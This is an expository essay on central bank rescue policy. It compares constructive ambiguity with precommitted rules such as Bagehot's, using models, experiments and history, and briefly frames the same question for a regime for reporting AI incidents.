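# Constructive ambiguity and precommitted rules for emergency rescue, from central banking to AI incident reporting

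## What a rescuer can promise, and why the promise matters before any emergency

Constructive ambiguity and precommitted rules are two policies for a body that may one day have to rescue others. Under constructive ambiguity, the rescuer deliberately keeps its terms vague so that nobody relies on its help. Under a precommitted rule, it publishes its terms in advance and binds itself to apply them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks* (2020) that people have argued since the London panic of 1866 over how explicit and how committed the terms of central bank help should be.

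### The lender of last resort

The rescuer in that argument is the lender of last resort, usually a central bank, which lends in a crisis to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere. Humphrey and Keleher (1984), in *The Lender of Last Resort*, trace the name to Sir Francis Baring, who in 1797 called the Bank of England the "dernier resort" of banks short of cash. They trace the first full theory to Henry Thornton's 1802 book.

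A hypothetical bank owes its depositors $90 million, which they can withdraw at any time. It holds $5 million in cash and has lent $95 million to home buyers, who will repay it over twenty years. Its assets exceed its debts by $10 million, which belongs to its shareholders. On an ordinary day, withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out, so $5 million in cash is enough. Then a rumour spreads, and every depositor wants to withdraw their money on the same day.

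The home buyers have missed no payments, but the bank cannot make them repay early. Other banks have heard the rumour too, and they cannot inspect twenty years' worth of mortgages by the evening. The bank could sell its loans, but a buyer who knows that it must sell today may offer 80 cents on the dollar. That would raise $76 million. With the cash in the vault, the bank would have $81 million, which is $9 million less than it owes. The $10 million its shareholders had in the morning would be gone by night.

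A central bank can interrupt this. It creates the currency that the depositors are asking for, so it can lend the bank $85 million and take the mortgages as collateral, which it keeps if the bank fails to repay. The depositors can then get their money, and many stop asking for it once they see that the cash is there. In *Central banks as lenders of last resort*, Domanski, Moessner and Nelson give a wider reason to step in: a failed bank inflicts losses on its creditors, and worried creditors may then desert other banks that hold similar assets.

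The bank in the example is illiquid, meaning that it cannot pay today although it owns more than it owes. A bank that owes more than it owns is insolvent, and a loan cannot cure that, because it adds as much to the bank's debts as to its cash. The loan can even harm long-term creditors. Depositors who leave early get the borrowed money in full and the central bank is protected by its collateral, so the long-term creditors share whatever remains. Tucker objects that a central bank that knowingly lends to an insolvent bank is shifting money from one group of creditors to another, which he regards as a decision for elected governments.

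The distinction is very hard to apply in a panic. The bank above is solvent by $10 million if its mortgages are valued at face value, but insolvent by $9 million if they are valued at the panic price. Which price is right depends on whether the panic ends, which depends partly on whether the central bank lends. As Domanski and colleagues point out, there may also be too little time to find out. A bank that was solvent when the help began can also become insolvent while it lasts.

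Rappaport and Vrbaski (2025), in *Solvency as a requirement for emergency liquidity support*, compared seven jurisdictions and found no common definition of solvency. The American test is based on a bank's present capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before creditors suffer. The euro area also accepts a credible prospect that the bank can rebuild its capital. Singapore asks whether the bank is viable. When Credit Suisse ran short of cash in 2023, the Swiss National Bank provided CHF 168 billion after the Swiss supervisor confirmed, at its request, that the bank was solvent. Tucker, in an expert opinion for the Swiss finance ministry, still allowed that the group might have been fundamentally insolvent "despite appearances". The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1999 that since a lender cannot clearly tell a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent, it must be prepared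 to act while in doubt. Kakes and van Schoot (2026) restate his argument in *Central banks as liquidity providers of last resort*.

### Moral hazard

Rescue also has a drawback that starts years before anybody needs it. Cash in a vault earns little, and the bank in the example would make more money by keeping $2 million there and lending the other $3 million. It holds back mainly because it fears a day like the one described. If its managers are sure that the central bank will lend to it cheaply, they have less reason to hold the cash. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else is expected to bear part of the loss. The bank's creditors also have less reason to watch it if they expect a rescue to cover them.

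Moral hazard comes from the expectation of help. A bank that expects the central bank to save it takes just as little care if that expectation is wrong. The rescuer's statements therefore matter in calm times, before it has lent anything.

Policymakers disagree about how much weight to give moral hazard. On 12 September 2007 Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee that rescuing reckless lenders would encourage herd behaviour and make later crises worse. Two days later the Bank was providing emergency support to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. That month Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, responded to the general argument by saying that the world had as much to fear from "moral hazard fundamentalism" as from moral hazard.

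### Vague terms, binding terms and their neighbours

Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate policy of not saying in advance whether, whom or on what terms one will rescue, so that nobody relies on being rescued. *Official lender-of-last-resort facilities prevent banking system failure*, a summary of work by Dong He, describes central banks that leave open what they will do, how and when, and decide each request as it comes. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten advanced economies took this approach in September 1974, after the collapse of the Herstatt bank had shaken international lending. They announced that it would not be practical to lay down detailed rules in advance, but that they were satisfied that "means are available and will be used if and when necessary." Banks could not tell from this statement whether they would qualify for help or what they would pay for it.

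Constructive ambiguity has to be deliberate, meaning that the central bank could say more and chooses not to. Rappaport and Vrbaski think some ambiguity is inevitable, because assessing a bank's future prospects takes judgment that no formula can replace. Vagueness that remains when a central bank is being as exact as it can is therefore not constructive ambiguity.

A precommitted rule is a set of rescue terms that the rescuer publishes before any emergency and binds itself to apply. The terms must be binding because a central bank can publish what it would probably do and remain free to do otherwise, and they must be public because other banks cannot plan around a promise made privately to one bank. The classic model is Walter Bagehot's advice to the Bank of England in 1873 to lend freely in a panic, at a high rate and against good collateral, and to say so beforehand. Humphrey and Keleher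 would have the central bank announce before any crisis that it will supply cash to the market as a whole but none to unsound banks.

Four other things look like one or other of these policies, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Constructive ambiguity requires discretion, the freedom to decide each case on its merits, but a rescuer can have discretion and still be open about how it will use that freedom. Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, proposes that the central bank publish the principles that will guide its choices. According to Domanski and colleagues, about half of the Group of Ten central banks had released statements of their approach to emergency lending by the end of 2006, and all of these statements left the central bank full discretion in practice.

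Ambiguity about what a rescuer will do is different from secrecy about help it has already given, and a rescuer can use one without the other. Enoch (1997), in *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations*, sees a use for some vagueness beforehand but calls openness afterwards essential, because without it nobody can review whether the help was proper. The US Federal Reserve does roughly the reverse at its discount window, the standing facility through which it lends to banks. It publishes the terms in advance and withholds the borrowers' names for two years.

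Economists often model constructive ambiguity as a lottery, in which the rescuer saves a bank with fixed odds, because odds are easy to put into an equation. In *Optimal Bailout Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, the rescuer follows a mixed strategy, choosing at random, with set probabilities, which of the banks that meet its condition to save. A bank that knows it has an even chance of rescue can count the help at half its value and set its cash reserve accordingly. A result proved for a lottery may not hold under real ambiguity, where the bank doesn't know the odds and two people may assume different ones. *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times* (Vinogradov, 2010) starts from the premise that bankers and depositors with identical information may still disagree about whether an insolvent bank will be closed. The managers could then be counting on a rescue while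 the depositors run because they expect none.

Like constructive ambiguity, a pledge never to rescue banks is meant to make them careful, but it is an explicit, precommitted rule. The pledge is hard to make credible. *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity* dismisses it because keeping it would cost too much when a bank was failing. This is a case of time inconsistency, where the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

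### The terms that can be vague or fixed

A rescuer need not choose between saying everything and saying nothing. Rescue has several terms, and each can be vague or fixed separately.

The most basic thing a rescuer can settle in advance is whether it will help at all, followed by whom it will help. The Swiss National Bank used to reserve emergency loans for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, but it has since announced a facility for every Swiss bank that is solvent, has collateral and makes the required preparations. The amount matters because a bank that is sure of some help, but not how much, cannot tell whether it would survive a run. On price, the aim in the Bank for International Settlements' *The evolution of central banks' lending operations* is for banks to borrow when they need to without coming to depend on the central bank. The rescuer can also set conditions,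 such as pledging collateral or submitting a recovery plan. Finally, it can decide whether to make the rescue public. *Designing frameworks for central bank liquidity assistance* (2017), from the Committee on the Global Financial System, describes a trade-off between making the central bank accountable through disclosure and the risk of unsettling the market by disclosing at the wrong moment.

Actual policies mix vague and fixed terms. In the euro area, national central banks make emergency loans to individual banks under the European Central Bank's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024). In the United States, Regulation A (Federal Reserve, 2023) sets out the terms on which the Federal Reserve may create emergency lending programmes for whole markets.

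| Term | ECB agreement | Federal Reserve emergency programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether help comes | Open: national central banks "may provide" it, and the ECB's Governing Council can object | Open: at least five Board members must normally vote for it, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and the Treasury secretary must approve |
| For whom | Largely fixed: banks that meet minimum capital ratios, or have a credible prospect of doing so within 24 weeks | Partly fixed: a broad market or sector; no insolvent borrowers and no programme designed to save particular failing firms |
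| How much | Open, with closer ECB scrutiny above €500 million and again above €2 billion | Open |
| Price | Fixed floor: in principle at least one percentage point above the ECB's standard overnight lending rate | Fixed in kind: above the normal market rate, at a level the Board sets at the time |
| Conditions | Mixed: collateral must "sufficiently protect" the lender; the borrower must produce a funding plan within two months | Mixed: security that satisfies the lending Reserve Bank; evidence that credit is not available elsewhere |
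| Made public | Open: the national central bank may disclose totals if it thinks this necessary | Fixed for the programme: its terms within seven days |

On both sides of the Atlantic, a bank can work out roughly what help would cost and whether it is plainly excluded, but it cannot be certain of getting any. The Federal Reserve publishes the classes and conditions of its ordinary discount window loans, but under Regulation A nobody is entitled even to these.

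Kakes and van Schoot find that central banks have moved away from constructive ambiguity since the financial crisis of 2007–09, though they still mostly keep loans to single banks confidential. The Brussels Times' *Enhanced ECB facility to curb foreign market risks, bolster policy transmission* describes a recent step in this direction, a revised ECB scheme for lending euros to foreign central banks. The scheme gives all of them standing access in principle and names grounds for exclusion, including money laundering and international sanctions. The ECB has thus largely settled whether help will come and for whom, which used to be the hardest things to learn about a rescue in advance.

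### How much care to take, and when to ask

Rescue terms affect two decisions a bank makes. Long before any trouble, it decides how careful to be, including how much cash to hold and how risky its loans may be. Once trouble starts, it decides when to ask for help.

Suppose the bank in the example loses $2 million more in withdrawals than usual on Monday. If its managers call the central bank that afternoon, there is time to inspect the mortgages and value them as collateral. If they wait, the withdrawals may die down, and then they pay nothing and nobody hears of it. But the bank may instead run out of cash by Thursday, after selling some of its loans at 80 cents on the dollar.

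How careful a bank is depends on how bad an emergency would be for it after any help. In deciding when to ask for help, it compares asking today with asking later, and much of what discourages it from asking today has nothing to do with the interest rate. Tucker describes how sound banks put off borrowing from the central bank, sometimes until it is too late, because they fear others will find out and think they are failing. If only desperate banks borrow, that suspicion becomes correct. Economists call this loss of standing stigma, and Kakes and van Schoot warn that both high rates and constructive ambiguity can worsen it.

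The terms of a rescue can improve a bank's decisions before an emergency and worsen them during one. A high charge for emergency loans gives the bank a reason to hold more cash beforehand, but also to delay asking for help when it runs short.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or comes close to causing serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits. The company or government responsible for the system then faces the same two decisions. If an international regime is to hear of such incidents in time to contain them, which terms of help should it publish and bind itself to, and which, if any, should it leave vague?

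## Constructive ambiguity: how vague terms are meant to deter risk-taking

Central banks kept their rescue terms vague long before anyone called this constructive ambiguity. The Group of Ten governors did so in 1974. Writers on central banking usually credit the phrase to Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who used it before the US Senate's banking committee on 2 May 1990. Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*, a secondary source that collects his remarks, reproduces the passage and cites the New York Fed's *Quarterly Review* for it. He called it "what I like to call 'constructive ambiguity'", which suggests that he thought of the label as his own but doesn't prove that he was the first central banker to use it.

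Corrigan told the senators that discipline would be better if the authorities did not reveal what they would do about a troubled institution, or how, or when. He thought this was especially true of large institutions. He granted that people in financial markets "do not like uncertainty, but that is just the point." He said that nobody could ever write a "cookbook" for such cases.

The cookbook remark and the remark about discipline are separate arguments. If nobody can write the cookbook, central banks have to be vague, whether or not vagueness does any good. The discipline argument implies that even a central bank able to publish its terms should withhold them, because bankers who are unsure of help will take fewer risks. Vinogradov describes this as the usual justification for the policy and cites a review by Enoch, Stella and Khamis for the International Monetary Fund.

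### A bank's choice between safety and risk

An invented example shows what the policy has to achieve. A bank can follow a safe strategy that earns $10 million, or a risky one that earns $20 million with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. If it fails and nobody rescues it, the bank loses $60 million. If the central bank rescues it, it loses nothing. Let p be the chance of a rescue if the bank fails. The risky strategy is then worth, on average and in millions of dollars:

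0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × (1 − p) × 60 = 4 + 12p

The risky strategy is worth $4 million if there is no chance of rescue and $16 million if rescue is certain. At p = 0.5 it is worth $10 million, the same as the safe strategy. A bank that cares only about its average earnings therefore chooses the safe strategy if p is below 0.5 and the risky one if p is above 0.5.

The central bank pays for the extra earnings. If a rescue costs it the $60 million that the bank would otherwise have lost, the risky strategy yields the two a combined $4 million on average, whatever p is, which is $6 million less than the safe strategy yields.

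The example also shows why an uncertain rescue is attractive. The central bank can remove the reason to gamble by refusing a little more than half of failing banks, and it can rescue the rest to spare the economy their failures.

The threshold of one half is specific to this bank, though. If the risky strategy earned $25 million instead of $20 million, it would be worth 8 + 12p, and the bank would stay safe only if p were below one in six. At $30 million it would be worth 12 + 12p, and the bank would gamble even if it knew no help would come. A central bank that treats all banks alike will deter some and not others, and it cannot see from outside how tempting each bank's risky strategy is.

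Bankers can also try to estimate p, and the openness after a rescue that Enoch, Stella and Khamis want would give them evidence. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, cites Goodhart and Schoenmaker's count of 104 failing banks around the world, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. A banker guided by this record would put p at about 0.7, which makes the risky strategy in the example worth $12.4 million. Few bankers would apply a worldwide average to their own bank, and they would look mainly at similar banks in their own country. But the record doesn't support the idea that bankers expect to be refused when a central bank says nothing.

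### Why a rescuer might save only some banks

Freixas had a more basic objection to central bankers' argument that banks would take more risks if they knew the rescue policy. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people do not make systematic mistakes when they predict what others will do. On that assumption, banks would work out the policy whether or not anyone published it, so keeping it secret would achieve nothing. Freixas therefore looked for a different justification, starting with the costs and benefits of rescuing a single bank.

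Closing a failed bank destroys the value it had as a going business and may damage other banks. A rescue avoids these losses, but it also repays all the bank's creditors. Deposit insurance protects the insured depositors in either case, so the rescue adds the repayment of uninsured debt. The rescuer therefore has to weigh the harm from closing the bank against a bill that grows with that debt.

In an invented example, closing a bank would do $15 million of harm, and the rescuer counts every dollar paid to uninsured lenders as a cost. The rescuer would therefore save a bank with $10 million of uninsured debt and close one with $30 million.

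If the rescuer cannot bind itself in advance, it makes this comparison after the bank has failed. Banks can predict its decision, and they arrange their borrowing to get the most out of the rescue. With the figures above, a bank could borrow just under $15 million from uninsured lenders and still be sure of help.

A rescuer that can commit to a policy in advance also considers how that policy affects the interest rates banks pay. Lenders who are certain of repayment charge no extra interest for the risk of failure, so a guaranteed rescue subsidizes banks. If the rescuer saves eligible banks only some of the time, lenders bear part of the risk and charge for it. This reduces the subsidy and still prevents some failures. Freixas finds that the best policy is often a mixed strategy of this kind, in which only banks with low enough uninsured debt are eligible. He reads this as a justification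 for "creative ambiguity".

The result changes when a failure would be very costly. Suppose that closing a bank would do $500 million of harm instead of $15 million. Each percentage point added to the chance that the rescuer lets the bank fail then costs society $5 million on average, which soon exceeds any saving on the subsidy. The rescuer does best to save such a bank every time, and Freixas takes this as support for the policy of "too big to fail". Corrigan had thought ambiguity most useful for large institutions, but in Freixas's analysis it stops working for these banks.

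Freixas then adds moral hazard. His result still holds when managers are tempted to take excessive risks, but it can reverse when the main worry is that lenders will stop monitoring the bank. Uninsured lenders monitor managers because they could lose money, so a rescuer that values this monitoring may help only banks with enough uninsured debt.

Freixas concludes that the case for never rescuing anybody is very weak, because a rescuer able to commit itself can nearly always do better with a mixed strategy. In his analysis, a central bank that judges each case as it arises, without committing in advance, ends up with the predictable policy that banks exploit. He says his result vindicates central bankers' discretion, but it seems closer to justifying a lottery whose odds the central bank fixes beforehand. Sticking to those odds takes as much self-restraint as following a precommitted rule,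 and some economists doubt that ambiguity restrains a rescuer at all once a bank is failing.

Freixas focuses mainly on how banks borrow. *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity*, by Sylvester Eijffinger and Rob Nijskens, examines the precautions a bank takes against a run. Their model has one bank and one regulator over two periods. The bank decides how much capital and cash to hold, and depositors then withdraw a random share of their deposits. No other bank will lend, as in a crisis, so if the bank runs out of cash, it fails unless the regulator helps. If it gets help, it pays a fixed penalty. Its investments then pay off with probability s. Otherwise they are worthless, the bank fails, and the regulator loses its loan.

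The regulator wants to keep its losses low. If it refuses help, it bears the cost of a bank failure, c. If it helps, it bears that cost only when the investments turn out worthless, but then it loses its loan as well. A bank with more capital and cash needs a smaller loan. The regulator is indifferent between helping and refusing when the bank's capital k and its cash l, both measured as shares of the bank's initial size, satisfy:

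k + l = 1 − 2sc / (1 − s)

For one graph, Eijffinger and Nijskens set s at 0.7 and c at 10 per cent of the bank's size. Capital and cash must then total about 53 per cent, although the legal minimum for the two together is only 10 per cent. The numbers are illustrative and show only the direction of the effect.

The regulator settles on helping some of the time, because a policy of always helping or always refusing would not last, and the bank responds by holding more than it must. If the regulator always helped, the bank would hold the bare minimum, and the loans would then be so large that refusing would be cheaper. If the regulator always refused, the bank would hold more than 53 per cent, and the loan would be so small that letting the bank fail over it would make no sense.

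The bank sometimes builds up only one kind of protection. If capital is very expensive, it keeps its capital at the legal minimum and holds more cash. If risky investments pay very well, it does the reverse. The regulator also rescues more often when a failure would cost it more, so ambiguity does not end lenient treatment of failing banks. A higher penalty makes rescues more frequent too, because the bank prepares better to avoid paying it. This suggests that a penalty could partly replace a low chance of rescue.

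Eijffinger and Nijskens assume, like Freixas, that the regulator can stick to its mixed strategy. They suggest that a legal mandate, accountability and a good reputation would make this possible. Their regulator never announces its policy, but this conceals very little, because the bank knows exactly what the regulator wants and can work out the odds of a rescue. The bank is careful in this model because there is a real chance that help will not come.

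*A Model of the Lender of Last Resort* (Huang and Goodhart, 1999) examines the rescue decision from the central bank's side. In their model, a central bank that worries mainly about contagion, the spread of trouble from one bank to others, is too ready to rescue, and banks take a lot of risk. If it worries mainly about moral hazard, it rescues too little and risk stays low. When it worries about both, it is only slightly less willing to rescue than when it worries about contagion alone. The best policy may not change steadily in one direction as banks get larger, so a banker cannot assume that a somewhat bigger bank is somewhat more likely to get help. Huang and Goodhart offer this as a rationale for constructive ambiguity. However, Eijffinger and Nijskens point out that the 2005 version of the model leaves out bank managers' incentives. It can explain why a central bank might not want to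 commit to one response, but it cannot show that managers become more careful as a result.

Santos and Suarez (2013), in *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies*, show how rescues can be random, as these models assume, even though no central bank draws lots. In their model, the central bank does not know at first whether a bank's failure would endanger the wider system. Suppose that the failure would be dangerous in 20 per cent of cases and that the central bank has an even chance of finding out in time. If it does not find out, it lets the bank fail, because the failure is probably harmless. It rescues the bank only when it learns that the failure would be dangerous, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Bankers lose control of the bank when it closes, so in the model they take less care as the chance of a rescue rises.

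If a bank's failure would probably be dangerous, however, a central bank that remains ignorant will always save it. Better information makes such a bank more careful, because the central bank might discover that it could safely let it fail. Santos and Suarez, like Freixas, find that a central bank is least able to keep a bank uncertain about rescue when the danger is greatest.

Some economists reject the argument for ambiguity altogether. Eijffinger and Nijskens cite a 2003 model by Cordella and Levy-Yeyati in which a clear rescue policy makes the bank's future business more valuable. The bank then has more to lose, which in the model outweighs the moral hazard.

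### When nobody knows the odds

In the models that favour ambiguity, bankers know the probability of a rescue or can calculate it. Vinogradov objects that there is generally no reason to assume this. Past rescues are a poor guide if the regulator's policy or the economy has changed. If only bankers had to estimate the probability, they could all form a similar guess, and the models would work with that guess instead of the true figure. But depositors have to guess too, and they may disagree with the bankers.

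Vinogradov (2007), in *Ambiguity, Efficiency and Bank Bailouts*, illustrates the problem with a small game. A regulator decides whether to rescue or liquidate insolvent banks, bankers choose between safe and risky investments, and depositors choose whether to trust the bank with their money. The regulator penalises bankers whose banks it rescues, so bankers prefer liquidation, which lets them walk away from their losses. Depositors prefer rescue because it guarantees their deposits.

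If everyone knows whether the regulator's policy is rescue with a penalty or liquidation, depositors put their money in the bank either way. If the regulator hides the policy, pessimistic bankers and depositors each expect the one that is worse for them, so they can't both be right. Bankers prepare for a rescue, while depositors prepare for liquidation.

| | Rescue, announced | Liquidation, announced | Hidden policy, both sides pessimistic |
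|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers | Invest safely, gain 0 | Invest riskily, gain 1 | Invest safely, gain 0 |
| Depositors | Deposit, gain 4 | Deposit, gain 3 | Stay away, gain 2 |
| Regulator | Gain 1 | Gain 1 | Gain 0 |

Depositors and the regulator do worse under the hidden policy than under either announced policy, and bankers do no better. The regulator cannot fix this by choosing a better policy, because nobody else can see which one it has chosen.

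In the fuller model of 2010, depositors demand more interest when they think a rescue is less likely. Suppose that a bank has put all its depositors' money into a risky investment that pays off with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns 60 cents on the dollar, while a safe investment would pay 2 per cent. Vinogradov's formula implies that depositors who are certain of a rescue will accept 2 per cent from the bank. They will want 6.7 per cent if they think the chance of a rescue is even, and 12.5 per cent if they expect none.

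This provides the discipline that Corrigan hoped for only if depositors can tell which banks are careful. If they can, a bank that holds only safe investments has to pay no more than 2 per cent. In a panic they usually can't, and they may then charge careful and careless banks the same rate or take their money out.

Vinogradov shows that such differences in belief lead to too little investment when the economy as a whole is very risky. This is a serious harm, but his model omits moral hazard, so it cannot show whether the harm outweighs the benefit of more careful banks. He assumes that the risky investment is worth making, so anything that discourages it is harmful. A central bank worried about reckless lending would assume the opposite and might welcome the same result. The model is most relevant in a crisis, when governments want banks to lend and depositors are already nervous. Vinogradov's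 remedy is to make rescues depend on economic indicators that everyone can observe, so that bankers and depositors expect the same thing.

### Whether people avoid unknown odds

Corrigan's argument depends on bankers disliking uncertainty. The evidence most often offered for this goes back to a test Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. A person can win a prize by drawing a red chip from one of two bags. One holds equal numbers of red and black chips, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Most people choose the bag with the known odds, even when they can pick the winning colour and so have no reason to expect worse odds from the other bag. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. A banker who felt the same way about rescue would consider an unknown chance of help worse than an even one.

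*Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested how general this preference is. More than 500 participants each received €20. Some could then win another €20, some could lose their €20, and others would either gain or lose €10. The chance was either one in two or one in ten. Participants first chose between a bag with known odds and one with unknown odds. They then worked through a list of nine such choices, which showed how good the known odds had to be before a participant preferred them. Participants chose their own colour before they learned anything about the task, so they had no reason to suspect that someone had filled the bag against them.

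Participants disliked unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of winning, as in Ellsberg's example. When they faced losses or small chances, they did not mind unknown odds or even preferred them.

A banker considering the chance of rescue faces a possible loss. In the example, the bank fails with probability 0.2 and may then get help, so the chance that it loses the $60 million is between zero and 0.2. Earlier experiments had found that people dislike unknown odds when a loss is unlikely. Kocher and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. A laboratory experiment with €20 at stake is limited evidence about bankers, who decide in committees and may lose their jobs. But Corrigan's premise needs evidence that people avoid unknown odds when they might suffer a loss, and the experimental results conflict.

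### Bankers who expect the best

If bankers don't know p, their behaviour depends on what they imagine it to be. One way to describe this, used in Vinogradov's 2007 paper, is to assume that people give some weight to the best possible outcome and the rest to the worst. In the example, the best case is a certain rescue, which makes the risky strategy worth $16 million, and the worst case is no rescue, which makes it worth $4 million. A banker who gives the best case a weight of w values the risky strategy at 4 + 12w, and so gambles if w is above one half. The central bank's real intentions don't enter this calculation, so an optimistic banker will gamble even if the central bank plans to refuse nine banks out of ten.

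Partial knowledge makes optimism less dangerous. Suppose the banker knows that p lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The risky strategy is then worth between $6.4 million and $11.2 million, and the banker gambles only if w is above three quarters. If the banker knows that p cannot exceed 0.45, the risky strategy is worth at most $9.4 million, and no amount of optimism makes it attractive. A central bank could therefore deter even the most optimistic banker by announcing an upper limit on its help, if bankers believed it, but it would have to publish one of its terms to do so.

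Bankers also differ, so ambiguity may deter some and encourage others. Suppose 100 banks face the choice in the example and the true value of p is 0.3. If they all know this, none gambles. If they do not, and their guesses are spread evenly between zero and 0.6, about 17 guess above one half and gamble, and about three of those fail. The average guess is correct, but the central bank could have prevented these failures by disclosing p.

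Now suppose the true value is 0.7, close to the record Goodhart and Schoenmaker found. If the banks know this, all 100 gamble. If they must guess instead, and their guesses are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, about 17 guess below one half and stay safe, so in this case the central bank gains by keeping quiet.

In this example, ambiguity helps a central bank that would rescue most banks and hurts one that would rescue few. A strict central bank would do better to announce its policy if it expected people to believe the announcement. Bankers can follow this reasoning too, and some may conclude that a central bank that says nothing is probably lenient.

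## Precommitted rules: Bagehot's lending rule and the work done by the penalty rate

A central bank can adopt a precommitted rule so that bankers don't have to guess its intentions. The classic dispute over such rules followed the London panic of May 1866, which began when Overend and Gurney stopped paying its debts. The firm dealt in bills, which were merchants' written promises to pay within a few months. Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873) calls it the most trusted private firm in England. Its failure frightened lenders so badly that, at the worst moment, only the Bank of England would lend even £50,000 of new money in London, even against government bonds. The Bank lent £13 million in a few days and emptied its £5.8 million reserve. The government then had to release it from the law that limited its issue of banknotes.

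### Bagehot, Hankey and the Bank's duty

That September the governor told shareholders that the Bank had not flinched from "the duty which we conceived was imposed upon us" of supporting other banks. *The Economist*, which Bagehot edited, took this to mean that the Bank would do the same in the next panic, and praised the governor for his clarity. Many of the Bank's directors disliked the article. They thought the governor had given only his own opinion, which could not bind the Bank.

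Thomson Hankey, a director and former governor, attacked the article in print. He described as "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in English banking the idea that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers "who have rendered their own assets unavailable". He thought the Bank should hold about a third of its deposits in cash, bear its full share of any sudden pressure, and otherwise behave like any other well-managed bank. He also thought the Bank could not feasibly keep enough idle money to meet everybody's needs in an emergency.

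Historians usually treat this as a warning about moral hazard. Hankey complains about bankers who tie up their own money and count on the Bank for cash, though he does not explain in the passage how a promise would make them careless. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2009), in *Bagehot for beginners*, suspect that the Bank also did not want to lose any freedom by committing itself to a policy. They compare its attitude with what central bankers now call constructive ambiguity.

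Bagehot would have preferred every bank to keep its own cash, but he thought it was too late to change London's dependence on one reserve. His best evidence against Hankey was how little cash the joint-stock banks of London held. If they had kept a third of their deposits in cash, as Hankey recommended, they would have held £30 million. All the private deposits at the Bank of England, where they kept their spare cash, came to only £18 million. They were already relying on the Bank, although it had never promised them anything.

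Silence had therefore not made bankers careful, and it left everyone unsure how much help would come in the next panic. Bagehot wrote that "the public have a right to know" whether the Bank accepted its duty. His answer to the worry about moral hazard was weaker, because his figures could not rule out that bankers who hold little cash when they are unsure of help might hold even less once they are certain of it.

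Conti-Brown, in *Review of Lombard Street* (2015), argues that Bagehot mainly wanted the Bank's directors to acknowledge openly that lending in a panic was their job. The Bank had lent freely in the panic of 1825, and on this reading Bagehot objected to directors who did the right thing and then denied any duty to do it. But Bagehot also wanted the Bank to change what it did. It lent on bills and government bonds, and nobody could say whether it would accept railway debentures, which were loans to railway companies and in his view just as safe. If the Bank turned away one merchant with good security, the news would spread through the market in half an hour and deepen the panic.

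### The six precepts

Writers now often credit the theory to Bagehot and Henry Thornton together. Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), lists six precepts in what he calls the Thornton-Bagehot version of the doctrine:

1. Protect the total stock of money, not individual institutions.
2. Let insolvent institutions fail.
3. Lend only to sound institutions.
4. Charge penalty rates.
5. Require good collateral.
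6. Announce these conditions well before any crisis, so that the market knows what to expect.

The sixth precept, which Humphrey credits to Bagehot, makes this a precommitted rule. Thornton had described something closer to case-by-case judgment. He wanted relief to be neither so generous that it spared bankers the results of their misconduct nor "so scanty and slow" that it harmed everyone else, and he admitted that central banks would often find this balance hard to strike. Bagehot thought that announcing the policy would itself help prevent runs. Depositors who know that a sound bank can always borrow have less reason to run, so the central bank may not have to lend at all.

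The second and third precepts require the lender to judge whether a bank is solvent, which is very hard in a panic. Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, points out that Bagehot's own test is easier to apply. The "sound" people in *Lombard Street* are those with good security, meaning whatever lenders accept in ordinary times. A central bank following this test could check a bank's mortgages and lend against the good ones without valuing the whole bank. The drawback is that an insolvent bank could also borrow against any good mortgages it still owned, whereas Humphrey's second precept would let it fail.

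Bagehot also gave no figure for the interest rate, saying only that it should be "very high". In 1873 Robert Lowe, the finance minister, put a bill before Parliament that would have let the Bank issue extra notes in an emergency only while it charged at least 12 per cent.

Lowe's bill dealt with a legal limit on the Bank's power to lend. An act of 1844 allowed the Bank to issue notes beyond a fixed amount only if it held gold against them, so it could not promise to lend without limit unless the government was ready to suspend the act. The government suspended it in the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, and Bagehot reported that everybody expected it to do so again. Mishkin and White (2014), in *Unprecedented Actions*, call this kind of arrangement a "contingent rule", which the authorities may depart from in extraordinary circumstances, provided that people understand when this will happen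 and expect them to return to the rule afterwards. Precommitment in this sense can include exceptions, but they must be predictable.

Humphrey thinks the Bank of England followed the six precepts more closely than any central bank before or since, and notes that Britain had no banking crisis after 1866. Contemporaries were less sure about the sixth. Cobb took Hankey's side in *Banks' Cash Reserves* (1891) and complained that it was still "an open question" whether the Bank kept its reserve only for its own depositors or for anyone who brought security in an emergency. He wrote after Barings, a London merchant bank, nearly failed in 1890. George Goschen, then finance minister, had just told an audience in Leeds that the country "only escaped by the skin of our teeth". The Bank seems to have carried out most of Bagehot's policy without ever making the promise he thought essential.

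Investors may have inferred the policy from what the Bank did. Bignon and colleagues looked at the price of consols, the standard British government bonds, in the weeks around each panic. An owner who can borrow against a bond does not have to sell it at a bad price, so a small fall suggests that owners expected the Bank to lend. Consols fell by about 9 per cent in 1847, 4 per cent in 1857 and 2 per cent in 1866. Bignon and colleagues conclude that the Bank had come to lend freely on consols and that the market knew it. But consols were the easiest case. Owners of railway debentures, whose uncertainty troubled Bagehot, had no such experience to go by.

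### What the high rate was for

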